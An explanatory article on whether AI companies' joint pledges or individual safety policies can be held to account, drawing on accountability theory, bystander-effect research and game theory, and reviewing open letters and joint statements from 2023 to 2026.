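# Collective and Individual AI Safety Commitments: Which Ones Companies Can Be Held To

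## What counts as a collective or an individual commitment

AI safety commitments are promises companies make about how they will test, guard, release or hold back their artificial intelligence systems. They concern severe harms, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems on its own. Companies have made many such promises since 2023, mostly without being legally required to. They make some jointly, by signing a pledge, accord or open letter with their rivals, and others individually, in their own company policies.

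People disagree about whether it matters if a commitment is collective or individual. Some argue that when every company makes the same promise, each can leave it to the others to keep. This is usually called diffusion of responsibility, which means that when several parties share a duty, each feels it less strongly or outsiders find it harder to assign blame. Others argue that some precautions make sense only if every company takes them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now argues this about parts of its own earlier policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company thinks that if it took these precautions alone, it might fall behind its competitors, and that this would be bad for safety.

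Most of the promises concern frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), which sixteen organisations agreed to, defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the definition when rivals overtake it. Some signatories (companies or people that have put their names to a joint text) are not mainly developers of such models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Nvidia, known chiefly for its chips, among the six companies that signed an accord at the White House in September 2026.

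A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. The company sets the threshold in advance, for instance at a given level of skill at helping with a chemical attack. It tests a model, adds safeguards if the model has reached the threshold, and then judges whether enough risk remains to hold the model back. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes that last decision by approving or rejecting recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees it. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary.

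### Accountability and follow-through

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written about the European Union, Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly enough to use as a test, though the word is often little more than a compliment. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which could be a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

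The word "may" is deliberate, because Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences, not their actual use, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. Consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only expose a failure can still hold someone to account if a parliament can act on it.

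This rules out transparency on its own, because posting a long safety report on a company website doesn't give any particular body the standing to question it. Bovens allows for voluntary account-giving, where an organisation explains itself to the public because it feels morally obliged to. He leaves open whether this amounts to full accountability, since the possibility of judgement and sanctions is often missing. Much of what AI companies offer the public is this kind of voluntary account-giving.

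Bovens also describes what political scientists call the problem of many hands, where outsiders struggle to work out who should answer for an outcome because many people contributed to it. He has in mind officials inside one organisation. One remedy is to hold the whole organisation responsible. Another is to make any one member answer for everybody, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of fairness except in small bodies such as cabinets. Both remedies work less well for a group of companies. The AI industry has no chief executive and no address where a court could send a summons, and it would be odd to punish one developer for what its competitor did.

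Follow-through means doing what was promised, as shown by evidence that an outsider can check. It is separate from accountability, since a company may be held fully accountable for a promise it breaks and can also keep a promise that nobody could have held it to. A good record of follow-through therefore doesn't prove that accountability produced it.

### One promise in five forms

Suppose Company A tests a new model and finds that it gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Its engineers add safeguards, but testers get around them. Company A releases the model anyway, in March. Whether it has broken a promise depends on what it promised. Here are five invented versions of roughly the same commitment, which is not to deploy a model whose risks nobody can reduce enough.

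| Form | The promise |
| --- | --- |
| Collective pledge | "We, the developers of frontier AI, will keep models off the market when their risks remain too high." |
| Joint text with individual duties | "Each undersigned company will publish a risk threshold and will deploy no model that stays above it after safeguards." |
| Single-company commitment | "Company A will deploy no model that stays above its published threshold after safeguards." |
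| Competitor-contingent commitment | "Company A will deploy no such model, unless a rival has released a comparable one without comparable safeguards." |
| Legal duty | "No frontier developer may deploy a model that stays above its published threshold after safeguards. The Attorney General may seek a civil penalty." |

A collective pledge is a promise whose subject is a group ("we", "the industry", "the field"), with no act assigned to any one member. Suppose AI companies jointly promise to keep models off the market if the risk is "too high", and Company A releases such a model in March. An outsider can show that the group failed to do what it promised. Showing that Company A broke its word is much harder, because the pledge doesn't specify what Company A had to do. Its rivals have arguably failed too, since they made the same promise, but they had no means of stopping the release. A leaked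 test report would be about the best evidence anyone could hope for, and it would show that Company A was reckless. It still wouldn't establish what "too high" meant or which member had to act on it.

In a joint text with individual duties, several companies sign one document and each promises to do the listed things itself. The Seoul text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced takes this form. The promise in the table is adapted from its commitment, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". If Company A is accused of breaking this promise, the charge is against Company A alone. To prove it, an outsider needs the threshold, the test results and evidence of the release. The threshold and the release are public, but Company A usually holds the test results. It may also reply that it assessed the remaining risk as below the threshold. The Seoul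 text leaves that assessment to the developer, although it also includes the principle that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

A single-company commitment is a promise by one named company about its own conduct. Proving a breach takes the same evidence as for a collective commitment, but the company can change the wording on its own. Company A could rewrite its policy in February and release the model in March without a breach, though it would deserve criticism for changing its promise. Anyone checking for a breach therefore needs the version in force on the day of release, and there can be many versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. A signatory to a joint text can't rewrite it alone, but may still be able to change its own approach. The Seoul signatories,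 for example, kept the freedom to do so as long as they explain the changes publicly.

Competitor-contingent commitments take effect, or may be relaxed, depending on what rival developers do. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's conduct can also raise a company's requirements. GovAI reports that Anthropic has committed to matching competitors' safeguards when these are more effective and Anthropic can adopt them at similar cost. To show that Company A broke either kind of commitment, an outsider also has to know how dangerous Company B's model was and how well B had protected it, and Company B has little reason to help. Without that information, even the leaked test report is not enough.

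This form is easy to confuse with advice. GovAI notes that Anthropic now presents some safeguards as "industry-wide recommendations". A recommendation about what all companies should do may be sincere and sensible, but it commits nobody, including the company that wrote it, so it belongs to none of the five forms.

A legal duty comes from a legislature and binds a company whether or not the company agreed to it. In the example, a public official could bring a case against Company A, and a court could order it to produce the unpublished test report. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because it rests on detailed standards. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is a real law in this field, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* does not list the ban in the table among the law's duties. The duties it does list include publishing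 governance frameworks and transparency reports, along with protections for whistleblowers. It is far easier to prove that a company has no framework than to prove that a risk is excessive. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains, and BillTrack50 (2025), a legislation-tracking service, gives the maximum as $1 million.

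### Five questions for any promise

The example turned on more than the number of companies involved. Five questions bring out the rest, and they apply to every case from 2023 to 2026:

1. Who is the subject of the verb?
2. Is the act specific?
3. Is there a date?
4. Who can check?
5. What follows a breach?

A promise's framing, meaning whether it is collective or individual, depends only on its subject. Promises also differ in how easily they can be checked. "Company A will develop AI responsibly" is an individual promise, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that Company A had broken it. The Seoul signatories undertook in a joint text to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, and anyone could check online whether they had done so by then. If vague promises also tend to be collective, a poor record for collective pledges might be due to the vagueness. A fair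 comparison needs promises that differ only in their subject, and these are rare.

A commitment has to be specific down to the meaning of single words. "Deploy" might mean a public launch, a trial with a few customers, or use by the company's own staff. A developer that promised only not to "deploy" a model could run it in-house for months and argue that it had kept its word. A promise to publish or build something also needs a deadline, because without one it is never overdue. A ban like the one in the example needs no deadline, since it applies at every release.

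A company's own staff, an auditor it pays, a government body or the general public may be able to check whether the company keeps a commitment. OpenAI's leadership and its board committee can question the people who run the tests, which may provide real accountability inside the company but gives outsiders nothing to inspect. A company that breaks a commitment can face a fine, a lost contract, bad publicity or no consequences.

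Commitments are best classified clause by clause, because one document can contain both collective and individual ones, and its title is a poor guide to which it contains. The accord of September 2026 is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which sounds collective, but several of its clauses impose individual duties. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes clauses under which "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and "each of our companies" is committed to the listed controls and audits. In the same document, the companies agree to meet regularly to work out safety standards. That is a collective commitment, because no company can hold such a meeting by itself.

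Identifying who is committed doesn't settle the other questions. The accord calls for each company to bring in an outside evaluator, but Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the text doesn't identify who that would be. President Trump, when asked whether the accord was binding, said it was "morally binding". In Bovens's terms, that could still lead to informal consequences, provided some forum judges the companies' conduct.

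Once the questions have answers, a promise can be judged kept, broken, or impossible to tell. Company A breaks its promise if it releases a model above its own published threshold, and keeps it if outside testers can confirm that its released models stay below that threshold. If it publishes no threshold or no results, outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise. They also can't judge a promise that depends on a competitor's actions when the facts about that competitor are missing. Silence shouldn't count as keeping a promise, because a company that has never announced a model above its threshold may have built none or may not have tested thoroughly. A promise with a deadline can be broken in one part and kept in another. For example, a company that publishes a framework three months late has missed its deadline but has kept its promise to publish from then on.

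"Impossible to tell" is a separate result because counting these cases as kept would reward companies for vague drafting, while counting them as broken would accuse some companies that did what they promised. The uncertainty isn't always accidental, since the company that made the promise often holds the evidence that would resolve it.

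## Why a shared promise may weaken or strengthen responsibility

The idea that people neglect a duty when they share it owes much to one experiment, which the psychologists Darley and Latané described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). The New York press had reported that 38 people watched a woman's murder from their apartments and that none called the police. Darley and Latané suspected that each witness had held back because there were so many others, not simply out of callousness.

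To test this, Darley and Latané seated students one at a time in small rooms and told them they would discuss the problems of college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One was of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and, on his second turn, began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long it took the student to leave the room and report the seizure.

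Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes in. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and to 31% among those who thought four others were. Everyone in the first group eventually reported the seizure, but more than a third of the last group never did. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), but chance would rarely produce differences this large.

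Darley and Latané suggest that people in a group are less likely to help because neither the pressure to help nor the blame if nobody does falls on anyone in particular. People who can't see what the others are doing can also tell themselves that someone is already dealing with it. The students who stayed put didn't seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané think they were still deciding whether to help.

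The victim needs at least one listener to help. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, independently of the others, the probability that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With the shares above, this is roughly 85% for one, two or five listeners. Each student was less likely to help in a larger group, but the greater number of students roughly offset this. The larger group mainly delayed help, which was considerably less likely to come during the first minute with five listeners than with one or two.

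Later research has confirmed the effect on individuals but made it look less alarming. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 of a standard deviation, a fairly modest effect. The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, which fits the theory that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster. It was also weaker when the bystanders weren't strangers.

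In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied street-camera footage of real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in during 90.9% of the 219 incidents, and on average nearly four did. Each additional bystander raised the odds of help by about 10%. The researchers counted even a calming gesture as help, and the cameras covered busy city centres, so the 90.9% figure might be lower elsewhere. They didn't test whether each person was less likely to help in a crowd than alone, so their results are compatible with the 1968 experiment. A crowd can contain several helpers even if most people in it hold back.

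The saying "when everyone is responsible, nobody is" combines the claim that each person does less when responsibility is shared with the claim that nothing gets done. The evidence is good for the first claim but much weaker for the second. For a pledge among AI companies, the second claim matters if one company's effort would be enough, and otherwise the first does.

### The volunteer's dilemma

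Economists and sociologists can explain the same behaviour without relying on feelings of responsibility. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which a single volunteer can provide something that benefits everybody. Suppose N companies have models with the same security flaw, and any one of them could fix it for all by reporting it to the government. Every company gains b if at least one reports the flaw, and nothing if none does. Reporting it reduces that company's gain by c, which is smaller than b.

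A company on its own would report the flaw, because b is larger than c. With several companies, each would prefer another to bear the cost. If they can't coordinate and all reason in the same way, the only equilibrium is for each to report it with some probability. Let q be the probability that a given company does nothing.

A company that acts gets b − c for certain. A company that waits gets b unless all N − 1 others wait too, so it can expect b(1 − q^(N−1)). These two amounts have to be equal, since otherwise every company would pick the better option and none would leave the matter to chance. Setting them equal gives

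q^(N−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

If each of N companies fails to act with probability q, the chance that nobody acts is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)), where c is the cost of acting and b is the benefit. If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, that chance is about 14% for a group of six, the size of the White House accord, and about 18% for a group of sixteen, the size of the Seoul commitments.

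| Companies | Chance that a given company acts | Chance that nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 6 | about 28% | about 14.5% |
| 16 | about 10% | about 18% |

The chance that nobody acts rises most with the first few companies. It never exceeds c/b, which is 20% here, however many more join. The companies don't gain from waiting, because each ends up with b − c on average, the same as if it had acted for certain.

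The model predicts individual behavior well but group outcomes badly. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play this game in groups of different sizes. As expected, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteers, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts.

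In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) studied participants who watched someone else lose money and could pay to stop the loss. In larger groups, each participant waited longer and was less likely to help, yet victims got help sooner and more often. Campos-Mercade attributes this to differences among participants, about 30% of whom never helped. A large group is less likely than a small one to consist entirely of such people.

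This suggests that sharing a task does harm when most people would act if alone, because the members of a group count on each other. When few people would, a group is more reliable because it is more likely to include someone who will act. The same economist tested this in *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), using 80 of the studies that Fischer and colleagues had collected. In 32 of them a victim was more likely to get help from a lone bystander, and in 48 from a group. Lone bystanders became more reliable than groups once about 80% of people would help if alone. If companies behave similarly, sharing a task among them does harm mainly when nearly all of them would have done it anyway, so someone who thinks few AI companies would act on their own has less reason to worry about sharing.

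AI companies can also talk to each other, unlike the students at the intercom. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational solution only when the players can communicate freely. Companies could agree to take turns reporting flaws or to split the cost. A joint text would solve the problem if it named who does the job, but not if it only committed "the industry" to reporting flaws.

This applies only to tasks that one company can do on behalf of everyone, such as reporting a common flaw or publishing a good test for biological weapons risk. Most of what AI companies promise is work that each must do for itself. However thoroughly OpenAI tests and guards its own models, it doesn't make Google's any safer. Google also can't assume that a rival is already testing Google's unreleased models, because only Google and those it gives access can test them. So free-riding of the kind in Diekmann's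 game can't explain why a company would neglect these duties.

Sharing commitments might still weaken them in another way. Campos-Mercade describes an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which a group could save a mouse only if every member made a costly choice. People were more likely to let the mouse die when in a group, possibly because a sacrifice seems pointless if someone else is going to ruin it. People at an AI company might similarly think that if they don't release a dangerous model, a rival will. However, Bartling and Özdemir found no such effect in a similar experiment about paying for leprosy operations, and they suggest that strong social norms might prevent it.

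### Many hands

Even when no company can leave the work to another, the problem of many hands that Bovens describes remains. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) first analysed it, with government officials in mind, and argued that treating responsibility as collective distorts it. Thompson (2014) explains in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, regardless of what each one did. Blame that ignores what people did also gives them little incentive to behave better.

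He thinks the problem is often less hopeless than it looks, because much depends on how broadly we describe the failure. In 2010 an oil rig that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous spill. It is hard to say who caused "the environmental harm", but much easier to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by three companies, BP, Halliburton and Transocean. The US government made BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating victims while investigators and courts were still dividing up the fault among the companies.

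Thompson discusses the commission on the terrorist attacks of September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. The most prominent failure it named was a "failure of imagination". Thompson remarks that this presumably means everyone should be more imaginative. A pledge that the AI industry will take risks seriously has the same weakness, because it doesn't make any particular company or person responsible.

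Thompson recommends appointing overseers in advance to watch for weaknesses in how an organisation works and get them fixed. If the overseers fail to do so, people know whom to blame. He admits that this involves more people, but each has a clearly defined duty. AI companies could appoint overseers under either a joint or an individual promise. A joint text could set up an independent office to monitor the signatories, or require each of them to name a responsible executive. A company could also write such a post into its own policy.

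Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996, listing the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are developers dismissing errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blaming the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software companies denying liability for products they own. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four for machine learning.

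These three barriers have little to do with whether a promise is shared. A company that has promised on its own to keep its models safe can still describe a dangerous failure as a bug or as something the model did. It also has its own problem of many hands, since hundreds of employees may have worked on the model. Replacing "we" with a company's name removes only part of one of the four barriers. It does settle who has to answer, and Cooper and colleagues point out that this can be whoever has the money to pay for the harm or the knowledge to explain it, even if they didn't directly cause it.

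### When restraint depends on everyone else

The argument for shared promises concerns precautions that a company would want to take only if its rivals took them too. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game. Suppose Companies A and B have each built a model that might be dangerous, and each must decide whether to release it. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

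| | B holds back | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A also prefers to hold back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), perhaps because an accident would hurt everyone. If B releases, A prefers to release too (2 rather than 0), because holding back would lose it customers without making the world much safer. Both holding back and both releasing are therefore stable outcomes. Both companies prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second if neither trusts the other.

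If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 4p to A and releasing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above two thirds. Companies need more confidence in each other as more of them take part. If restraint pays off only when all of them hold back, and each decides independently, a company in a group of six needs to be about 92% sure that each of the others will hold back, and a company in a group of sixteen needs to be about 97% sure.

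A joint promise could help by raising these expectations all at once, which is the logic behind Anthropic's argument for industry-wide precautions. But one company's firm and credible promise is enough when there are only two companies and both really have the payoffs in the table. If A commits first and B believes it, B's best choice is to hold back as well. With sixteen companies, one promise may not be enough, because B would still have to worry about the other fourteen.

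B can't learn much from A's signature alone, because A gains if B holds back, whatever A itself intends to do. Even if A plans to release its model, it would rather get 3 than 2, so it has a reason to sign the pledge and encourage B to keep it. Shared promises should therefore come with outside checking. B needs some way to check what A is doing, or grounds to think that A would suffer for breaking its word.

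The effect of a shared promise depends a lot on whether the companies are in an assurance game. Suppose that releasing a model while a rival holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, because the company that releases it captures the whole market. Each company then does better by releasing, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a pledge without penalties is unlikely to hold. A fine of more than 1 for each company that releases would restore the assurance game, and a fine of more than 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

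Outsiders can't see a company's real payoffs, and companies in both situations might say they would hold back if everyone else did. The claim is more believable when a company says exactly what it would do if its rivals agreed, and how anyone could check whether it did.

### Rebuke and reputation

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert gives a different reason to value shared promises. In her best-known example, two people go for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain, but a stranger on the same path wouldn't be. Gilbert says this is because the two have made a joint commitment. They created it together, so neither can cancel it alone, and each owes it to the other to do their part.

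If this is right, a joint promise entitles each company to demand that the others keep to it, which separate company policies do not. When Anthropic changes its own policy, OpenAI can criticise the change, but Anthropic doesn't owe OpenAI an explanation. In Bovens's terms, a joint promise makes each company a potential forum for its rivals. Competitors are unusually well qualified for this role because they understand the technology and may notice when another company is cutting corners.

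Signing the same document may not be enough to create a joint commitment. Sixteen companies that each promise to publish a safety framework may just have made sixteen similar promises to the public. For Gilbert, the parties must openly express their readiness to be committed together. A document could express that readiness and also list what each company has to do, so it could give rivals a right to complain as well as giving outsiders something to check.

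A company with the right to complain may also choose not to. If it has missed the same deadline, it has good reason to keep quiet about a rival's failure. A complaint may look like an attempt to harm a competitor, and the public learns nothing from one that stays private. Still, people sometimes enforce norms at their own expense. Philpot and colleagues cite economic experiments in which participants frequently paid to punish others who had broken a norm.

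Companies also have a reason to care how safely their competitors behave, because they partly share a reputation. The commission on the Gulf oil spill concluded that the failures at BP, Halliburton and Transocean cast doubt on the safety culture of the entire industry, so careless companies could hurt even a careful driller. This risk is one reason some industries have set up bodies to police their own members. A serious accident at one AI company could likewise damage the reputation of the others.

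Reputational pressure works best when most signatories keep the promise. If fifteen out of sixteen companies publish a framework on time, a joint list of names makes it easy for journalists to spot the one that didn't. But if ten miss the deadline, each can point to the other nine, sharing the blame as Darley and Latané described.

### How far companies resemble bystanders

The students in the seizure experiment had a few minutes to decide and couldn't consult each other, whereas AI companies have months, along with lawyers and staff whose job is to follow what competitors publish. Darley and Latané thought that communication between bystanders might counteract the diffusion of responsibility. Fischer and colleagues also found a weaker effect among bystanders who weren't strangers, and the leading AI companies know each other well. Both differences suggest that the effect should be smaller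 among companies.

Other differences point the opposite way. A student who left the room to get help lost nothing to the other listeners, whereas a company that delays a model may lose customers to its rivals. The danger is also harder to recognise. A man heard choking over an intercom is plainly in trouble, but the evidence that a new model is dangerous may consist of ambiguous test results. Campos-Mercade describes how bystanders in unclear situations take each other's calm as a sign that nobody needs help, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. An AI company could make the same mistake if it saw its rivals releasing similar models and concluded that they had found nothing to worry about.

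Companies don't feel guilt or duty as students do, although the people who run them may. The parts of the theory that depend only on incentives, such as free-riding, apply to companies more easily, and so does outsiders' difficulty in assigning blame. The psychological part applies to employees. An engineer can assume that the duty under a joint pledge falls to another company or another department. If the company made the commitment alone, the engineer could only assume that the duty falls to another department, and naming a responsible executive would make that harder too.

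The largest difference is that the bystanders hadn't promised anything. They had to decide whether an emergency was their business, whereas a signatory has already said that it is. The experiments by Darley and Latané, Goeree and colleagues, and Campos-Mercade changed the number or kind of people in a group. None compared a promise that begins with "we" with the same promise from one named company, so they don't measure how a pledge's wording affects whether an AI company keeps it.

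To test directly whether collective wording affects how well companies keep their promises, researchers would have to give similar companies the same duty, deadline and penalty, randomly assign collective or individual wording, and compare how often the companies complied. There are too few frontier developers to do this well, and they are unlikely to accept randomly assigned promises. It would be much easier to test how outsiders react. Researchers could describe the same broken promise to two groups of people, changing only whether the original text said "we" or "Company A", and ask each group who was to blame and what should happen to them.

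## Open letters and joint statements, 2023 to 2026

Open letters are the least binding kind of joint text about AI safety. Most people sign them as individuals, even if they run an AI company, and most letters amount to requests for someone else to act. The requests vary widely in how specific they are and who is supposed to carry them out.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is the earliest and most specific of the well-known letters. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technology, published it that March, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked "all AI labs" to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs couldn't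 arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request didn't extend to all AI research or to products already on the market.

The call for a pause specifies who should act, what they should do, when they should start (now) and the minimum length. Its weak point is the threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", because a lab only really finds out how powerful a model is by training it. A cap on computing power would have been easier to check. The signatories quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of their computing power, and replied that the point had come, but they didn't include such a limit in the pause.

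The signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training did not promise anything. There were eventually 31,810 of them, including Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google hadn't commented when Fortune (2023) first reported on the letter, and no leading lab later announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. So for a while OpenAI may have done roughly what the letter asked, but it didn't agree to do so or give outsiders any way to check.

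Musk spent the six months of the proposed pause building a competitor, xAI. The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* says he signed the letter shortly before he incorporated the company, but TechCrunch's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition* implies that xAI already existed when he signed, which fits the Nevada filing of 9 March 2023. Either way, founding a company didn't go against the letter, which was only about training models beyond GPT-4. xAI released its first model, Grok, in November 2023, after the six months were up, and itself ranked Grok below GPT-4. Stability AI also kept releasing models, none close to GPT-4's level.

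The pause would therefore have hindered these two very little. A limit at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI, and perhaps Google and Anthropic, while everyone further behind caught up. People who feared the technology and people who wanted six months to close the gap both had a reason to sign. Musk testified that he had signed because he wanted AI safety "to be prioritized", which may be true, but his signature is weak evidence for it.

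### The extinction statement

Two months later, the heads of the leading labs, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, did sign a joint statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* states in a single 22-word sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) remarked that the new statement was hardly more nuanced, but that it dropped the call for a pause.

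The sentence doesn't say "we" or name an action, so it isn't even a collective pledge. OpenAI could have dismissed its entire safety staff the next day without contradicting it.

The centre, a non-profit, deliberately kept the sentence short. It explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. A belief is common knowledge in a group when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this. A public list of names is a good way to create common knowledge if the names are real, and the centre confirmed them by email or personal contact. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the risk should be confronted by "the AI industry and governments around the world", a phrase that doesn't identify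 any particular company or government.

### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

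The call for a prohibition sounds much tougher than a six-month pause, but it gives companies less to do. Only a government can prohibit something across an industry, and the signatories didn't ask any company to stop in the meantime. They also didn't say how many scientists make a consensus "broad" or who would measure the public's support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell describes it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

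The signatories are an unusual mix that includes the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute's website gives two different signature counts. The statement's own page lists 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a list of open letters elsewhere on the site gives 134,015. The two pages may date from different times.

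Very few of the signatories work at the companies concerned. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts the signatories among current staff at eight developers: six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind, four at OpenAI, and none at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The only signatory from corporate leadership was Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai.

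The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the letter with no demands but not the two that called for a halt. Three letters are a small sample, and someone who fears the technology can have good reasons to reject a particular halt. But if lab leaders generally sign only letters that require no sacrifice from them, the letters they sign will tend to be vague.

The forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* accuses company heads of inconsistency. Its writer points out that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all said they would slow down if they could, or wish they had more time, and sees little difference between those remarks and the statement. The writer also finds their belief that coordination could never happen "awfully convenient". But the positions do differ, because someone can want more time and still oppose an open-ended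 prohibition with no agreed test for lifting it.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Many lab leaders signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then backed the statement as companies, and stresses that the signatories weren't asking anyone to stop.

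The employees' reasoning again fits the assurance game. They write that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they ask for tools that would let everybody slow down together. This explains why they don't promise to pause, but not why they promise nothing else. Companies could start designing ways to verify a slowdown without slowing down themselves. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like to see labs start on such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

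### Two statements on cryptography

Two joint statements from December 2026 make a better comparison than any of these, because Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, three days apart, and both were about post-quantum cryptography. This is a family of encryption and digital-signature methods that should stay secure against quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption in use today.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency called for an immediate switch to post-quantum cryptography in national security systems. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day on behalf of eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. The companies supported the government's advice that organisations should switch "as soon as possible" and said they were working to help, but none gave a date for switching its own systems.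 The statement was much like an open letter from that August. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies used that letter to call for "collective action" to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published a second statement by themselves. OpenAI posted the same text with its own name first. The companies disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They committed to moving "our own systems" to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out", and to finish moving the critical ones sooner (Anthropic, 2026).

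| Text | Who should act | What they should do | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs, failing that governments | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At once, for at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Treat the risk as a priority | No date |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | In practice, governments | Prohibit development until two conditions hold | No date |
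| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US government | Support an effort to build tools for slowing down | No date |
| Eight-company statement, 2 December 2026 | Organisations in general | Switch to post-quantum cryptography | "As soon as possible" |
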